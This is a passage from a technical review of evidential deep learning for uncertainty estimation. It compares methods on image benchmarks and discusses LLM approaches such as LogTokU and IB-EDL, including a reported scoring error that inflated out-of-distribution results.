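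On ImageNet, the 2018 method did worse than the ordinary network on all three tests, by more than the variation between runs. The only non-evidential method in the table that it clearly beat was the feature-density detector, and only on similar images. The posterior network's OOD detection was only a little better than guessing. It had to estimate a separate density for each of 1,000 classes from 16 features, so the problem may be scale more than the general idea. The natural posterior network, tested only on CIFAR-10, again usually rated unfamiliar images as less uncertain than familiar ones, with AUROCs of 0.256 and 0.220. Two teams have now found this, using mostly different OOD images.

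The differences in abstention look small but are easier to judge as error rates. On CIFAR-10, the average error rate on accepted images was 1.3% for the 2018 method and 0.3% for the ensemble. On ImageNet, it was 9.3% for the 2018 method, 7.3% for the ordinary network and 6.5% for the ensemble. Part of the 2018 method's higher error rate may come from less accurate classification rather than worse ranking of its answers. Paplhám and colleagues correct for this by comparing each network's curve with the curves that a perfect and a random ordering of its answers would give, but the averages in the table are uncorrected.

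The ensemble had ten members and took about 25 hours to train on ImageNet, versus about three for a single network. Converting the ten networks' predictions into a set of probabilities, instead of averaging them, raised the AUROC for detecting very different images. It rose from 0.928 to 0.952 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.820 to 0.828 on ImageNet. The ensemble's training time is a good reason to look for a faster method, but on ImageNet the ordinary network took as little time to train as the 2018 method and performed better.

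### How much tuning could change

The 2018 method might have done better with other settings. Hofman and colleagues generally took settings from the original papers. For the 2018 method, they used a final λ of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet, far above the 0.0001 that gave Shen and colleagues the best detection. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, removing the penalty raised the precision-recall area by about two points. If the AUROC rose by a similar amount, the 2018 method would match the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, but not the ensemble. It would still score below the ordinary network on ImageNet, where the gaps are about four points.

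All the ImageNet networks started from the same weights, produced by ordinary training, and then trained for 20 more epochs. This could favour methods whose loss is close to the one used in ordinary training. It should also have made the ensemble's members more alike, so the results may understate how well an ensemble of separately trained networks can do.

*Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* reports that the loss, the penalty and the activation substantially changed how well evidential networks abstained. Dirichlets fitted to an ensemble's outputs did as well or better. They ranked inputs by the Dirichlet's total variance,

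(1 − Σ Pₖ²)/(S + 1),

which is large when the probabilities are evenly spread or the total strength S is low. This suits abstention, where both are reasons to withhold an answer. The comparison is not one of equal cost, however, since the fitted Dirichlets need several networks.

Simple detectors based on feature distance can also beat an ensemble. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged each detector's AUROC over images of house numbers, unrelated CIFAR-100 classes and random noise. Distance to the nearest training images in feature space scored 0.897, and an ensemble of five networks scored 0.883. Ray's own detector scored 0.948, beating every other method tested, including the 2018 method. It uses a small network to combine the distance from an image's features to each class with two other scores. But that network was trained on 5,000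 images of house numbers, and one of the three test sets contained other house numbers, so the comparison favours Ray's detector.

Ray also found that pulling each class's features closer together improved accuracy but lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. Features that separate the known classes well are therefore not always good for recognising unknown ones, and posterior networks have the same difficulty.

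Another test of whether a score identifies missing knowledge is to use it to choose which images to label. Hofman and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and let each method choose another 1,000 in each of nine rounds. Accuracy averaged over the rounds was 62.2% for the 2018 method, 79.5% for the posterior network and 84.3% for the ensemble. An ordinary network that received randomly chosen images reached 79.4%. The 2018 method may have done badly because a strong penalty interferes with learning from few labels, rather than because vacuity chose the wrong images.

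These comparisons cover a narrow range of images and networks. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and the ResNet design dates from 2015. Neither Hofman and colleagues nor Ray tested an image transformer, so their rankings may not hold for newer networks.

Developers of evidential methods still report better results than these. Yoon and Kim describe their 2026 mixture of Dirichlets as state of the art on several uncertainty tasks. Their network also uses spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply its features can change with the input. The feature-density detector in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark also uses it, so a fair test would compare the mixture with an ordinary network that has spectral normalisation too.

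## Evidential uncertainty for large language models, 2025 and 2026

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary (over 100,000 for Llama 3.1), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each step is a classification, but Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) explain in the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that methods for classifiers can't be applied directly. A classifier has a fixed list of answers and produces one distribution per input, while a language model has a virtually unlimited range of answers, produces a new distribution for every token, and takes on whatever task the prompt describes.

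A low token probability may also reflect uncertainty about wording rather than facts. When asked for the capital of France, a model may split its probability between starting with "Paris" and starting with "The", although both lead to the same answer.

Earlier evidential work on language, such as that by Davies and colleagues, avoided these problems by sorting whole texts into a few classes. Since 2025, some researchers have instead reinterpreted the token scores of existing models, and others have fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter.

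### Reading token scores as evidence

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, proposed LogTokU, which estimates uncertainty from logits, the model's scores before softmax. It needs no training and only one answer from the model. When they asked Llama 2 to name a president, the most likely first name, "Barack", had a probability of only 0.377 because many other names were also correct. They argue that probabilities cannot distinguish a question that appeared three times in training, with three different answers, from one that appeared 3,000 times with the same three answers. They expect the logits to be higher in the second case.

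LogTokU takes the K tokens with the highest scores and uses those scores as Dirichlet parameters α₁ to α_K, with sum S. It then computes

aleatoric uncertainty = −Σ (αₖ/S) × (ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(S + 1)),

epistemic uncertainty = K / Σ (αₖ + 1),

where ψ is the digamma function. The first formula is the average entropy of probability vectors drawn from the Dirichlet. The second is the vacuity, but it adds 1 to each score, as if the scores were evidence and not yet Dirichlet parameters.

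Suppose K is 2 and the scores are 20 and 18. The epistemic uncertainty is 2/40 = 0.05, and the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.68, just below its maximum of 0.69. Yet softmax clearly favors the first token, with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. LogTokU treats the choice as almost an even split because a Dirichlet's mean depends on the ratio of the scores, while softmax depends on their difference.

### What fixes the level of the scores

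Adding 10 to both scores gives 30 and 28, and lowers the epistemic uncertainty from 0.05 to 0.033. Subtracting 15 from the original scores instead gives 5 and 3, and raises the uncertainty to 0.2. The softmax probabilities are the same in all three cases, so the model would generate the same text.

Softmax discards the shared level of the scores, which can also change from one context to the next. The last layer computes each score by multiplying a token's weights by the model's internal state, so adding the same vector to every token's weights shifts all the scores equally, by an amount that depends on the context. Reliability estimates based on these scores could therefore favor different tokens in two models with identical probabilities.

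Ma and colleagues respond that training constrains the overall level of the scores. They rewrite cross-entropy as an evidential loss plus terms that limit the scores. The rewriting is correct, but it only adds and subtracts the same quantities, so the total loss does not change. If the first token is correct, the loss is still 0.127 both for scores of 20 and 18 and for scores of 30 and 28.

They also present a theorem that each training step raises the sum of the top K scores. If the correct token is among the top K and the step acts directly on the scores, the rise equals the learning rate times the total probability of the tokens outside the top K, which is tiny once the top K hold nearly all the probability. The sum would also keep rising on repeated passes through the same text, so it isn't a count of separate observations.

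The same step leaves the sum of the scores over the whole vocabulary unchanged, so their average level probably depends on the initial weights, weight decay and other details of training. If training keeps the average score near zero, each score is just its difference from that average, which can be calculated from the full list of probabilities, and softmax would have lost no information. If the average varies with the context, it may still be related to how familiar the context is, but the loss doesn't require this.

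Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) similarly proved in *Evidential Transformation Network* that, in a model flexible enough to fit all its training labels, cross-entropy can approach zero whether the total strength stays finite or grows without limit. Ma and colleagues exclude distilled models, which learn to match a larger model's probabilities, because these models' scores no longer reflect the strength of the evidence, though ordinary training on text also rewards only the right probabilities.

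### Results on tweets and factual questions

Even without a fixed scale, the scores could be useful for ranking. Ma and colleagues first tested this on SemEval, a collection of tweets that can each express several emotions. The model named one emotion, and LogTokU scores determined whether it named a second. A correct second label earned a point, and a wrong one could lose a point. Across six Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, LogTokU beat the best competing method by 1.6 to 11.4 percentage points. However, the competing methods used the highest probability or the entropy, and the probability of the second label itself would have been a more direct comparison.

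The other test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that models answer in their own words. LogTokU calculated each token's reliability as the reciprocal of the product of the two uncertainties, then averaged the reliability of the least reliable tokens to score the whole answer. The comparison included methods that sample several answers. The best known of these is semantic entropy, which uses a second model to group answers with the same meaning and then computes the entropy over the groups. If seven out of ten answers mean "Paris" and three mean "Lyon", the entropy is 0.61, however the answers are worded.

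Ma and colleagues judged correctness in two ways, with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers, and with Llama 3 8B as a judge. The AUROCs for separating correct from incorrect answers were:

| Model | Entropy, BLEURT | Semantic entropy, BLEURT | LogTokU, BLEURT | Entropy, judge | Semantic entropy, judge | LogTokU, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.643 | 0.492 | 0.718 | 0.553 | 0.540 | 0.591 |
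| Llama 2 13B | 0.725 | 0.537 | 0.798 | 0.590 | 0.572 | 0.619 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.691 | 0.495 | 0.718 | 0.563 | 0.562 | 0.567 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.686 | 0.573 | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.595 | 0.662 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.665 | 0.540 | 0.736 | 0.583 | 0.579 | 0.611 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.640 | 0.629 | 0.697 | 0.553 | 0.568 | 0.610 |

LogTokU leads in every row, but its advantage over semantic entropy is much smaller under the judge, which is supposed to assess meaning more than wording. On Llama 2 70B, a variant of semantic entropy omitted from the table also reached 0.567. An AUROC of around 0.6 is weak for abstention, because a wrong answer gets a higher reliability score than a right one in about four out of ten pairs.

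The result also depends on how many tokens the uncertainty score includes. On Llama 2 13B, under BLEURT, LogTokU beat entropy by 7.3 points with the 25 least reliable tokens but by only 0.3 with all the tokens. The sampling methods used ten answers at a fairly low randomness setting, which may have understated the model's uncertainty. All these figures come from LogTokU's developers. The method can't be used on most commercial models because their token scores aren't available to users.

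### Counting answers and passages

Sampled answers are closer to evidence in the sense of subjective logic, since each one is an observation of the model's output. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues point out in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) that the usual entropy estimates ignore meanings that the model could have produced but that don't appear in a small sample. If ten sampled answers all agree, semantic entropy is zero, but an opinion with a prior weight of 2 would still have an uncertainty mass of 2/12, or 0.17. The samples show how the model behaves, not whether its answers are true, so a model that always repeats the same false answer would look reliable under either measure.

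Outside documents can provide evidence about the world. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) treats each passage that a system retrieves before answering as an observation and applies the Dirichlet mapping to these observations. They may not be independent, because several web pages may have copied one source. Pooling reports from witnesses has the same weakness.

### Fine-tuning with an evidential loss

Fine-tuning on a small dataset tends to make a language model overconfident. In *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. The model answered 68% of the test questions correctly, but its calibration error was 30 percentage points. The 2018 method reduced this to 14 points. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the method's penalty, which does not limit the evidence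 for the correct answer.

Their method, IB-EDL, limits evidence with an information bottleneck. In general, a bottleneck trains an internal quantity to keep information about the answer while discarding other information about the input. Here that quantity is the set of scores for the answer letters, before softplus turns them into evidence. For each letter, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, draws 20 random scores from the corresponding normal distribution, and averages the squared-error loss over the draws. The loss also includes β times

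½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 2 log σ),

which is the KL divergence from the predicted normal distributions to standard ones, up to a constant. The μ² term makes large evidence expensive. A mean score of 3 costs 4.5 and a mean score of 10 costs 50, before multiplying by β. When answering a question, the model averages 20 draws, which adds less than 2% to the computation.

The bottleneck does not pull the model towards a vacuous opinion, which would have a vacuity of 1. If it removed all the information, every mean score would be zero, and softplus would turn each into 0.69 units of evidence. With four options, the vacuity would be 4/6.77, or 0.59. The strength β, like λ in other evidential losses, also sets the best amount of evidence regardless of the number of training questions.

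The calibration results were strong. The table gives the errors in percentage points for Llama 3 8B on six sets of questions. Laplace-LoRA approximates a Bayesian distribution over the small set of weights that fine-tuning adds to the model.

| Questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ensemble | Laplace-LoRA | 2018 method | IB-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 19.7 | 18.2 | 18.5 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
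| ARC-Easy | 7.2 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 10.5 | 10.1 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 17.3 | 16.1 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| SciQ | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| RACE | 8.0 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

IB-EDL's accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning. The ensemble helped little, perhaps because all its members started from the same pretrained model. The comparison did not include temperature scaling, which corrects overconfidence with little computation. In another test, Li and colleagues scrambled 30% of the training labels and found that IB-EDL was the most accurate method overall.

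### The fifth answer option

Li and colleagues also reported that IB-EDL detected unfamiliar questions well. After fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on OpenBookQA, they used vacuity to separate OpenBookQA questions from those in ARC-Challenge (AUROC 0.93) and ARC-Easy (AUROC 0.95).

McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, found an error behind these figures. OpenBookQA questions have four options, and so do 99.5% of ARC questions, but the released code scored the ARC questions as if they had five. Vacuity is K/S, so with S fixed at 20, changing K from 4 to 5 raises it from 0.20 to 0.25 without any change in the model. In the released code, S also changed, because the fifth option received whatever evidence the model gave the letter E. McNamara, who did the work at Accenture Labs, retrained the models with the original code and scored the same predictions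 both ways:

| Unfamiliar questions | IB-EDL, five options | IB-EDL, four options | 2018 method, five options | 2018 method, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.967 | 0.670 | 0.866 | 0.601 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.961 | 0.596 | 0.855 | 0.546 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.941 | 0.597 | 0.873 | 0.650 |
| MMLU mathematics | 0.979 | 0.865 | 0.951 | 0.918 |

CommonsenseQA does have five options, so for the four-option score McNamara left out the questions whose answer was E, which changed the test set as well as the scoring. An independent implementation and a second model, Qwen3.5 9B, gave similar drops. The low corrected scores on ARC are not necessarily a failure, because ARC and OpenBookQA both consist largely of science questions, and one is unlikely to be unfamiliar to a model trained on the other. Vacuity still worked fairly well on mathematics.

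McNamara traced the setting to the code for Laplace-LoRA and found it in later projects too. McNamara argues that comparisons within each project remain fair because the setting applied to every method, but the table suggests otherwise, since IB-EDL beats the 2018 method on CommonsenseQA with five options and loses to it with four. Methods without a Dirichlet were probably at a disadvantage too. An evidential model gives even an absent option a Dirichlet parameter of at least 1, which lowers the model's confidence, while softmax can give that option almost no probability. In Li and colleagues' tests, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.63 on ARC-Challenge and 0.58 on ARC-Easy, close to IB-EDL's corrected results.

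The calibration results held up. McNamara reproduced IB-EDL's competitive accuracy and calibration, which were measured on familiar questions with the right number of options.

The problem is specific to multiple-choice tests, where the number of options can vary from one set of questions to another, while an image classifier trained on ten classes always outputs ten. The answer letters also have no fixed meaning across questions, so evidence for "B" can't be a count of earlier cases of B. A related concern applies to the out-of-distribution test in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025). According to McNamara, the test compares reviews in two classes with questions in ten, and the largest possible entropy is 0.69 for two classes but 2.30 for ten.

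### Adding evidence after training

Chun and colleagues leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and train a small network to rescale its scores. For each question, this network predicts a distribution over a single positive multiplier, which preserves the order of the options. Softplus then converts the rescaled scores into evidence.

They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, using the area under the precision-recall curve for identifying correct answers. This metric measures how well the method ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, which a model needs to abstain on its likely mistakes. A random ranking would score about the model's accuracy, which was between 80% and 90%.

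| Method and score | RACE | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, highest probability | 0.971 | 0.969 |
| Dropout sampling, highest probability | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| IB-EDL, highest probability | 0.962 | 0.943 |
| IB-EDL, total strength | 0.927 | 0.831 |
| Rescaled scores, highest probability | 0.976 | 0.972 |
| Rescaled scores, total strength | 0.960 | 0.946 |

The new method improved on ordinary softmax by less than one point. For both evidential methods, ranking answers by highest probability worked better than ranking them by total strength, so total strength, the measure of missing evidence, was less useful for deciding when to abstain. IB-EDL did worse here than in its original paper, partly because Chun and colleagues adapted every method on the smaller validation sets. Its accuracy on OpenBookQA was 81.6%, compared with 89.0% in the original paper for the similar Llama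 3 8B.

In its supplement, *Evidential Transformation Network* describes its method's benefits as largely empirical and cites the criticism that evidential training doesn't guarantee a faithful measure of epistemic uncertainty. It suggests that the success of a single multiplier may reflect the limits of current evidential losses.
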